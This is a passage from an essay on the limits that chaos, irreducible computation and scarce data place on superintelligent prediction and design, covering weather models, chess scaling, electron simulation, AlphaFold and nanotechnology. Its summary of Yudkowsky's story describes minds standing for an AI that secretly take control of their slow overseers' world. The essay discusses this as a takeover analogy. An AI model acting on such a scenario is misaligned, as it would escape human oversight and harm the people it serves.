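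One of Pangu-Weather's networks advances the weather 24 hours at a time, and another advances it one hour at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour network, tiny errors grow quickly, more as they do in physical simulations, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps, so it has more chances to add errors of its own, but the team saw the same pattern in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on complete data behaved more like the true system, yet their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times larger than those of models trained only on coarse data.

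The team's explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small motions without tracking them. If so, choosing what to ignore can improve a forecast in a way that better instruments alone would not. The team also mentions an old estimate that forecasting from past records alone would need 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to the present one. Current models don't need such a match, and after learning from about 40 years of data they rival the best physical simulations.

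A superintelligence might therefore forecast large weather patterns three or four weeks ahead, which would help farmers and power companies. None of this work suggests that anyone could forecast a particular storm a year ahead.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger argues that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. His critics attack this step, and his own essay contains the best evidence against it. He explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it away from the discs, where its motion is chaotic. The best players can keep playing until they are too tired. The 12-bounce limit on prediction therefore hardly affects their scores, and they would play in much the same way if it were 120 bounces.

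Steering also needs much less precision than forecasting. To predict 100 bounces on Heninger's table, a forecaster would have to know the starting position to within about 3 × 10⁻⁷² metres, which is impossible to measure. A player who could move the discs slightly would only have to measure the ball's position after every bounce and correct the error, which grows fivefold each time. An ordinary high-speed camera might be accurate enough.

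The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a general method in 1990. A chaotic system keeps passing close to patterns that it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The controller chooses one of these patterns, waits until the system comes near it, and applies small, well-timed nudges to keep the system on that pattern.

A toy model of an animal population shows how this works. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible, and let next year's be r·x·(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. When r is 3.9, the population varies chaotically from year to year. The only nonzero population that would stay constant is x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436, and any small deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year.

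Suppose the population reaches 0.7486, which is 0.005 too high. If the controller does nothing, the population will miss the target by about 0.0096 next year. If the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.95 for that one year, the population will miss by about 0.0002, and the next nudge can be much smaller. Each time, the controller changes r by about ten times the deviation, a factor that can be estimated from records of the population without knowing the equation. A controller who can make only tiny nudges must wait longer for the population to come close enough to the target.

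Such small nudges are effective because of the same sensitivity that ruins forecasts. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with the little fuel it had left. They fired its engines briefly at well-chosen moments, but most of the change in its course came from the Moon's gravity during repeated passes.

Sometimes a controller doesn't need to measure anything. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright and recovers from a small push. For small vibrations the condition is (aω)² > 2gℓ, where a is the distance the pivot moves each way, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the pendulum's length. For a pendulum 10 centimetres long and a pivot that moves 1 centimetre each way, about 22 vibrations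 a second are enough. This pendulum is unstable rather than chaotic, but vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which is chaotic when it swings freely.

### What steering requires

Most steering does need constant measurement, and this is the best reply to the critics. AI Impacts gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to produce the same kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time. For example, people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but to steer it they would have to adjust the seeding every day as new errors grew. If the controller loses contact with the system, the system soon drifts off the intended course.

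The first condition could rule out precise control of a brain. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of its own atoms, the controller would need to act on atoms inside the skull. But someone outside could control the brain through what the person sees and hears if most of the uncertainty comes from those signals. The evidence does not yet show which case is closer to the truth.

These conditions turn part of a superintelligence's prediction problem into an engineering problem. To steer a large system, it would need sensors and machinery in many places, working quickly and continuously. Without them, even a very intelligent system would have poor control, and might do worse than a simple controller with a fast connection. Engineers already use fast controllers to hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors, where speed matters more than intelligence.

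The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument about long-term goals. They think detailed prediction helps most over short periods, so a superintelligence running a company might have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts the conclusion, partly because chief executives may owe their jobs to other qualities, such as charisma. Long-term plans can also be revised along the way. An executive who revises a ten-year plan every month mostly needs to be right about the next month, and greater intelligence could help with each revision.

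Unlike weather, human opponents can make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide which side to show will win half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent is.

But randomness protects a player only in some games. Engineers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A fast camera watches the human hand, and the robot forms the winning shape within a few milliseconds of recognising the human's choice. A human who chose by rolling dice would still lose. A weak army that moves at random can likewise lose to a much stronger one that sees where it has gone.

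### Designing around chaos

An engineer usually has more freedom than a forecaster or a pinball player, because the engineer chooses the system. Every logic gate in a computer chip pushes its output back towards a clear 0 or 1, so a small error in voltage shrinks at each step instead of growing. In the formula, λ is negative, so there is no prediction horizon. A chip can therefore carry out billions of steps in a row exactly as its designers intended, even though the electrons inside it move randomly. Similarly, traffic engineers try to lay out roads so that cars flow smoothly, rather than predict chaotic traffic.

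If some chaos is unavoidable, a designer can often work with averages. The designer of a wind turbine needs to know roughly how strong the worst gust in the next 25 years is likely to be, but not when it will come. An aircraft designer needs the average drag on a wing more than the path of each swirl of air behind it. The atoms in a folding protein also move chaotically, but AlphaFold can often predict the final shape because many different paths lead to it.

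A designer who relied on a chaotic system's past averages could be badly wrong. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into any of several quite different patterns depending on how they start. More intelligence might help find the warning signs, if there are any.

Critics also object that if chaos ruled out superhuman engineering, it would also rule out engineering that humans have already done. Humans live in the same chaotic world, with worse instruments, and have still built airliners and vaccines. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near our level only if humans had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and nobody has shown that. The objection refutes anyone who infers a general limit on technology from Heninger and Johnson's examples, but not Heninger and Johnson themselves, who claim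 only that some skills have low ceilings.

Chaos limits engineers most when they cannot choose the system, as with an economy, an ecosystem or the atmosphere. Even then, they can often choose a different task. Steering hurricanes away from Florida would require measuring the atmosphere continually and intervening day after day, and it might still fail. Engineers could instead protect Florida by designing houses that survive hurricanes, which does not require forecasting any particular storm.

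## Problems with no computational shortcut

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because forecasters cannot measure the world exactly. But even someone who knows a system's rules and its exact starting state may be unable to work out what it will do, because the calculation is too long. A designer who cannot compute how a new material will behave has to make it and test it, rather than rely on thinking alone.

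People who argue that computation will hold back a superintelligence tend to mix up three claims. One is that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn how they end is to run them. Another is that some problems include cases that no method can solve exactly in a reasonable time. The last is that adding more computing power often brings smaller and smaller improvements.

### Processes that have to be run

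In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step. Many of his examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all update their colours at the same time according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules.

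Some cellular automata are easy to predict without running them. Suppose a cell turns black whenever it or either neighbour was black, and the row starts with one black cell. The black block grows by one cell at each end per step, so after a million steps it will be 2,000,001 cells long.

Wolfram's rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of these was true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Writing 1 for black, a single black cell gives 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the pattern soon looks random. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* explains that nobody can expect to find the outcome of a million steps with much less work than running them all. Wolfram points out that, unlike with chaos, the forecaster has complete information and still has to do this work.

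However, it is very hard to prove that a process has no shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld, two physicists who studied all 256 rules, knew of only one, rule 110, that anyone had proven irreducible. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) points out that no general procedure can decide whether a process has a shortcut, so people usually conclude that there is none after failing to find one. A superintelligence might search more thoroughly than people have.

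Even an irreducible process can be predictable in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and found new rules that correctly describe the blocks for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Rule 146, for example, looks random cell by cell. But if the cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow a simple rule. A block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so every black region shrinks steadily until it disappears.

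The method failed for rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not tell whether they lacked computing power or the cause was deeper. For rule 110, the only predictable description they found was that a particular pattern of five cells never appears after the start, which is nearly worthless. So their work shows that complicated processes often have simple features, but not that these are the features an engineer would want to know.

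Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and thinks AI could help find them. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour, then had it continue new examples. It predicted simple behaviour well but got only the rough outline of complicated behaviour. Longer training helped, but he doubted it would help much more. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the network was small and learned only from examples.

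Irreducibility also limits how many steps a predictor can skip, but not how fast it can compute each one. A computer that simulates each step a thousand times faster than the real process can predict the outcome long before it happens, without any shortcut. Engineers run into difficulty when the simulation is much slower than the real process.

### Problems that are hard in the worst case

A delivery driver who must visit n towns and return home can choose among (n − 1)!/2 round trips. That is 181,440 trips for 10 towns and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. A computer checking a billion trips a second would need nearly two years to check every trip for 20 towns, and about 10,000 times the age of the universe for 30.

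Cleverer methods avoid checking every route, but nobody has found one that is always fast. P is the class of problems that some method can always solve fast, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked that fast. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, then no method can be fast and exact on every case of an NP-hard problem, whoever or whatever is using it.

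We can infer little from this about the cases people meet in practice. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a 178-day walking route, proven to be the shortest possible. Such proofs usually drop some of the requirements for a valid route, which makes the problem easy. The shortest solution to the easier problem cannot be longer than the shortest valid route, so its length is a lower bound. The solver then restores requirements until the bound equals the length of a route it has already found.

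Exact answers still take a great deal of computing. A similar tour of 49,687 British pubs took 18 months and the equivalent of 250 years on a single processor, according to University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The largest case in University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* came from chip design and dates from 2005–06, so the record has grown little if at all in two decades. Coming close takes much less computing. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world, the University of Waterloo reports a route at most 0.0471% longer than the best possible, so even an unlimited intelligence could shorten it by less than one part in 2,000.

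### Chess and the price of each improvement

Extra computing can keep helping even as each further gain requires much more of it. Suppose a chess program considers ten moves at each player's turn. It must evaluate 10⁴ positions to look four moves ahead and 10⁶ to look six ahead, so each additional move takes ten times as much computing. Real programs ignore most of the bad moves, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

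*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%.

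In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question Good's intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, yet chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. Felten asked what would happen if machine design followed the same pattern. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then over a time T it grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, and there is no explosion. He found this plausible but did not claim to know that machine design works this way.

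Some readers objected that the straight line comes from the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about several board games. A tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(242/400), or about four. Measured by odds, the programs therefore improved exponentially. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo was the natural scale, because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone argued about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

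Neither scale measures what an improvement is worth. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing was associated with an improvement of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in three-day temperature forecasts. In offshore oil exploration at BP, it was associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the easiest oil already being gone. They left out three other oil companies for lack of good data, so BP's figure may not be typical. Both relationships are linear in the logarithm of computing, but the second improvement is large enough that an oil company would pay for the extra computing.

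In chess, steady linear gains took programs beyond human competition. Programs improved by about 38 Elo points a year, and by 2021 the best of them, Stockfish, was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating any human has reached. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 2% against it. Ratings of humans and machines are not strictly comparable, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

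Felten also predicted that programs would level off within a few years, because no player can do better than perfect play. He cited research that put a perfect player's rating at about 3600. It isn't clear that programs have levelled off. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more. These tests compare each version only with the one before, so they don't show how far the programs are from perfect play.

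The limit is easier to see in small games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), programs gained about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training until they played perfectly. Widening the board by one cell multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. At that rate, perfect play would soon become impractical on larger boards, but a program can beat people while playing far from perfectly.

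### The cost of simulating electrons

For an engineer, the most important calculations of this kind concern electrons, which largely determine a material's properties. One such property is the band gap, which affects what light a solar cell can absorb and sets the colour an LED emits. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary materials, the Schrödinger equation, for a century, but it is hard to solve.

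Every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve for them one at a time. The exact solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to each possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a computer divides space into K points in each of three dimensions, one electron has K³ possible positions, and N electrons have K^(3N) possible arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten points per dimension, the computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers repeat because electrons are interchangeable, but about 10⁵⁴ would remain.

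Storing the whole answer takes this much space, but useful parts of it may take less. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, the average number of electrons at each point. Describing the density takes K³ numbers, or 1,000 in the example above, instead of 10⁸⁴. Density functional theory (DFT) uses this shortcut, but nobody knows the exact formula linking density to energy, so chemists have to approximate it.

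The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to an even cloud. It is fast, but its band gaps for common crystals are often too small by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, called GW, accounts for how other electrons rearrange around each electron and partly hide its charge. LDA's running time grows roughly as N³, and GW's roughly as N⁴. The table is based on two assumptions: LDA needs one minute on a supercomputer for 100 electrons, and the two methods differ only in how their running times grow.

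| Electrons in the calculation | Time with LDA | Time with GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW makes errors that matter. In 2006, Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. A quick version of GW was off by 20% or more for some materials. A fuller version did much better, but it was still off by 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals, and by 11% for zinc oxide. Chemists have since improved these methods, but no practical method guarantees an error below 1% for a material it hasn't been tested on.

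Even a perfect calculation would not be enough, because it would describe a perfect crystal. A real piece of silicon has impurities and defects that change its properties, and someone has to measure them. Chemists therefore use calculation mainly to narrow down which materials to test. A rough method might discard 90% of several thousand candidates, and a slower one most of the rest. Chemists then make and test the few that remain.

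### Gwern's replies, tested on chemistry

The writer Ramez Naam used chemistry to argue against a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Chemists can now buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, and their calculations are still hard. He thought designing better minds would probably be hard in the same way.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this kind of argument. The argument, as Gwern reconstructs it, is that most important tasks are computationally hard, so a better mind could handle only slightly larger ones, for slightly greater rewards, and would have little effect on the world.

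One reply is that typical cases are often easier than the worst ones. The tour of Korean bars and much of chemistry are good evidence for this. In many materials, the electrons interact weakly enough that fast approximations work. But in others, such as the copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, the electrons interact so strongly that the usual methods fail. An engineer looking for a better superconductor may have to work with these materials.

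Gwern also argues that an approximate answer is usually enough. This is true for sieving, where a 20% error may only mean testing a few more candidates, but less so for predicting the speed of a chemical reaction, which depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts in that energy, less than 2% of the strength of a typical bond between carbon atoms, makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of ten. A chemist therefore needs a very good approximation to tell whether a catalyst will work in an hour or a day.

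If a problem is too hard, people can often change it. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that sees poorly but can follow lines painted on the floor. Similarly, a chemist could choose materials whose behaviour is easy to calculate, though this might miss the best ones. A more radical change would be to use a quantum computer, which stores information in quantum states and so doesn't have to write out the whole wavefunction. Today's machines are too small and make too many errors to settle most questions that chemists care about, but a superintelligence might build a better one. This approach fails when the designer can't choose the system. For example, a drug has to work in the human body as it is.

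Gwern's last reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. The chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, would be expected to score 94% in a single game against Carlsen at his peak. If every game were a win or a loss with those odds, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Companies compete too, and a slightly better battery might win a market. But a chemist working on a catalyst has no opponent, and the catalyst must be good enough to do its job. Small gains in prediction matter here mainly because they save tests. If better calculations raised the share of candidates that work from 1% to 2%, the laboratory would need on average 50 tests to find a success instead of 100.

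More computing power, which Gwern also mentions, helps some methods much more than others. A thousandfold increase would let chemists handle ten times as many electrons with LDA and between five and six times as many with GW, but only one more electron with the exact wavefunction. So a superintelligence would gain much more from finding better approximations than from building bigger computers, though nobody knows how good an approximation can be while remaining practical to compute.

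Gwern's general conclusion still holds after these tests. Human chemists face the same mathematics, so the mathematics can't show that a machine would stay near their level. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. But the chemistry case shows that better rules of thumb may still leave many experiments to do.

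### Proteins: a shortcut that learning found

Naam's list of exponentially difficult problems included some cases of protein folding. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes. Theorists have proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard in simplified models.

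Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be going through every possible shape. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, so natural proteins are far from the worst case, and they have regularities that AlphaFold learned to use.

One of these regularities comes from evolution. If two units touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often needs a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold compares the protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species, and units that tend to change together are probably close to each other. It combines such clues with patterns learned from known structures, without solving the Schrödinger equation. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

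Computing power contributed, though it is hard to say how much. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose by 6.7 points for every tenfold increase in computing, but they compared only five programs. The programs that used more computing also used newer ideas, so some of that increase may be due to the ideas.

AlphaFold predicts the finished shape of a protein but not how the chain folds into it. It does less well with proteins that have few known relatives, switch between shapes or have floppy parts with no fixed shape. A single mutation that ruins a protein may hardly change the prediction. Chemists also can't tell from the shape whether a drug that sticks to the protein will cure patients. The 2024 version can predict how proteins fit together with drug-like molecules, but less reliably when the fit is unlike those it was trained on. Biologists have many more good guesses than before,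 but they still test the important ones.

AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which researchers founded in 1971 and had filled with about 170,000 structures by 2020. Some of these structures took years of work. Materials scientists have no comparable collection of measured band gaps. Much of their models' training data comes from DFT calculations, and a model trained only on these will also learn their errors. It may run thousands of times faster than DFT, but it needs measurements or more exact calculations to become more accurate.

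## Designing from little data: thought experiments and the case of nanotechnology

Researchers can improve a model that lacks data by making new measurements or by getting more out of the old ones. People who expect a superintelligence to need very few experiments are counting on the second method. Nobody can test this on a real superintelligence yet, so they have argued mostly from thought experiments and designs on paper. Two of the most disputed examples are a short story about a message in the stars and a 1980s plan for machines that build things molecule by molecule.

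### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (May 2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the flickers as ones and zeros. The pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests the rows of a picture. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

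After years of work, people have two main theories. Either the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it describes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second picture arrives and rules out the leading automata. Ten years after that, a third shows how the objects accelerate, and people have to make major revisions to their five-dimensional physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. They eventually conclude that slow-witted aliens are running their universe as a simulation, and they take control of the aliens' world before the aliens notice anything.

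The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. The theory would be under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". The superintelligence might need only one frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

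Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence. It gives every hypothesis a probability, and after each observation it multiplies that probability by how strongly the hypothesis predicted what happened, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about 1,000 times its weight.

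On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. A reasoner therefore needs at least 30 bits to pick one hypothesis out of a billion equally likely ones. An uncompressed frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 22 million bits. One participant in the debate guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. If so, the number of bits in the frame isn't the obstacle, and Yudkowsky is right that a limit can exist and still be absurdly far away.

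### What the frames contain

A computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated the claim in April 2023 and argued that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. With the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel photograph contains little more information than a low-resolution one. Frame 2,001 of a video of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

An AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further across the picture than those near its edge, and some disappear round the side. From this, titotal thinks an AI could work out that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object.

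With a third frame, the AI can measure acceleration. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames taken a time t apart, its acceleration is (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/t². At 30 frames a second, gravity makes the apple fall about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which a webcam could easily show. But the AI knows neither the time between frames nor the size of an apple, so it can't convert the measured acceleration into metres per second squared. It also needs a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant.

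A falling apple also doesn't show that masses attract each other. Suppose the webcam shows two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives a force between them of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so in ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres towards the other. (titotal's essay gives a figure about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by mass, but either distance is invisible.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

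Many other theories fit the frames. The camera might be in an accelerating rocket, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's theory requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, and titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against that. This is one of the weaker steps in the argument, because Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions, not large objects, and 10²⁵ is short to write down. A reasoner that had thought of attraction between masses might find planets a quite natural hypothesis.

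### Listing a theory and confirming it

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate the claim that the AI would list general relativity among its hypotheses from the claim that it could confirm the theory.

Three webcam frames of a falling apple cannot confirm general relativity over Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than a nanometre over a fall of one metre. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same picture, and a Bayesian's odds between them are the same after the three frames as before.

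Astronomers could tell Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity apart because they had much better measurements. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured the positions of stars near the Sun to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend their light by 1.75 arcseconds.

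Yudkowsky's claim was about listing a theory as a hypothesis, but titotal thinks the wording implies deducing it. A monkey at a typewriter could type Einstein's equations without deducing anything. A theory is useful to an engineer only if it is probable enough to act on.

General relativity's place on the list depends on how simple it is. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that Newton's law only seems simpler because we learn it first. Einstein's equation is also short, for someone as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat geometry. It is much harder to compute with, but this doesn't count against it in Solomonoff induction, which ignores running time. titotal replies that Einstein's theory was natural given the theory of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, which he already had, while the AI would have only three pictures.

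The pictures might still contain hints of that physics. Drops of water on the apple bend light, and a cheap lens leaves coloured fringes at the edges of things. From these, an AI might work towards a theory of light, then electromagnetism, and then relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, through colour filters the AI knows nothing about, and nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from those. A spectrograph would make the task much easier, so a better instrument could help more than many extra frames.

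Others argue that apples are evidence against purely Newtonian physics, because a Newtonian world would have no stable atoms or chemistry, and so no fruit. But titotal had deliberately illustrated the essay with computer graphics of an apple and some grass, made by programs that contained no theory of gravity. An AI that inferred general relativity from these pictures would have been right about the programmers' universe but wrong about how the apple moved. Defenders answered that somebody must have made the pictures, and that this was a clue about the wider world.

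Another problem is that the laws of physics are only a small part of what a hypothesis must include. To predict pixels, a program must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple. Describing them might take a megabyte, compared with less than a kilobyte for the laws. Solomonoff induction penalizes every bit equally, so it might prefer slightly wrong laws that make the rest of the description shorter.

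### The computing power in the story

An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction considers every possible program, so general relativity is among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame. A real machine can't do this, because there are 2^8,000 programs of 8,000 bits alone, or about 10^2,408. It would have to guess which few were worth trying. Yudkowsky says that the theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it.

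His characters have finite minds but a great deal of time. Three days for the aliens are half a billion years for the people in the story, who therefore think roughly 60 billion times faster. At 100 times human speed, the fastest Amodei imagines for an AI, a decade of thought about one frame would take more than five weeks.

An animated version of the story, *That Alien Message* (Writer, 2024), led to another argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, titotal objected that the people in the story have a whole universe to compute with, including real experiments in their own physics, while an AI has only the hardware that humans give it. titotal also objected that the people deduce from a video of creatures handling a rock that the creatures evolved asexually, although countless kinds of creature could handle a rock in the same way. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt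 agreed that the story is a poor analogy for the risks of AI, but still found it a fairly reasonable way to get a feel for why a very superhuman AI would be dangerous.

The story also makes the AI's task unrealistically hard in one respect. A real superintelligence would start with the whole published record of science, as titotal acknowledges. It would not have to rediscover gravity, but it would have to design something new from measurements that people made for other reasons. Nanotechnology is the case that people have argued about in most detail.

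### Drexler's machines on paper

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for machines that would build objects by holding molecules in exactly the right places to react. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) is the best-known work of exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known physics allows but present tools cannot build. Exploratory engineers use large safety margins and try to show that a device would work at least moderately well. They don't need to find the best design or know yet how to make it.

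Drexler summarised his case in letters that appeared in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He described a computer-controlled factory that would fit on a desk, where conveyors would carry molecular parts and arms of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. Machinery would bring molecules together instead of leaving them to collide at random in a liquid, as in ordinary chemistry. This should prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

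The factory would be productive because small things can repeat a movement quickly. An arm a million times shorter than an ordinary robot's, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many strokes per second. If an arm contained ten million atoms and placed a million atoms per second, it would handle its own mass in ten seconds.

Heat is an obvious threat to such a machine, because it makes every part vibrate. The typical sideways error of an arm's tip is

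σ = √(kT/s),

where s is the arm's stiffness, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The chance that the tip is off by more than a distance r at a given moment is e^(−r²/2σ²). For r = 0.1 nanometres, this is about 6 in a million. Doubling the stiffness squares the chance, reducing it to about 3 in 100 billion. This is why Drexler favoured materials as stiff as diamond.

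This calculation does what exploratory engineering is supposed to do, using well-tested physics to show that heat alone doesn't make the machine impossible. But it covers only errors of position, and molecules in exactly the right place could still react in the wrong way.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be sticky, so an atom might not come off them.

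Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to position the molecule. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, treated this as a concession. But Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make anything that is unstable in it. Biology has never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

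Drexler pointed to reactions that chemists already use to make metals, semiconductors and diamond, some of them without liquid. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he argued, the designer would choose different conditions or make something else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the desired one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably made up anything but "a very, very short list."

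Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council's review, discussed below, mentions that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis works in a non-watery environment. Finally, Smalley was wrong to conclude that the machines are impossible because Drexler had given him no working strategy for building one.

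But Smalley was right to ask about the list of reactions, and Drexler didn't answer him. Drexler wrote that his analysis had survived ten years of scrutiny. Checking calculations can expose mistakes, but it doesn't show that an untried reaction works.

### The 2006 review

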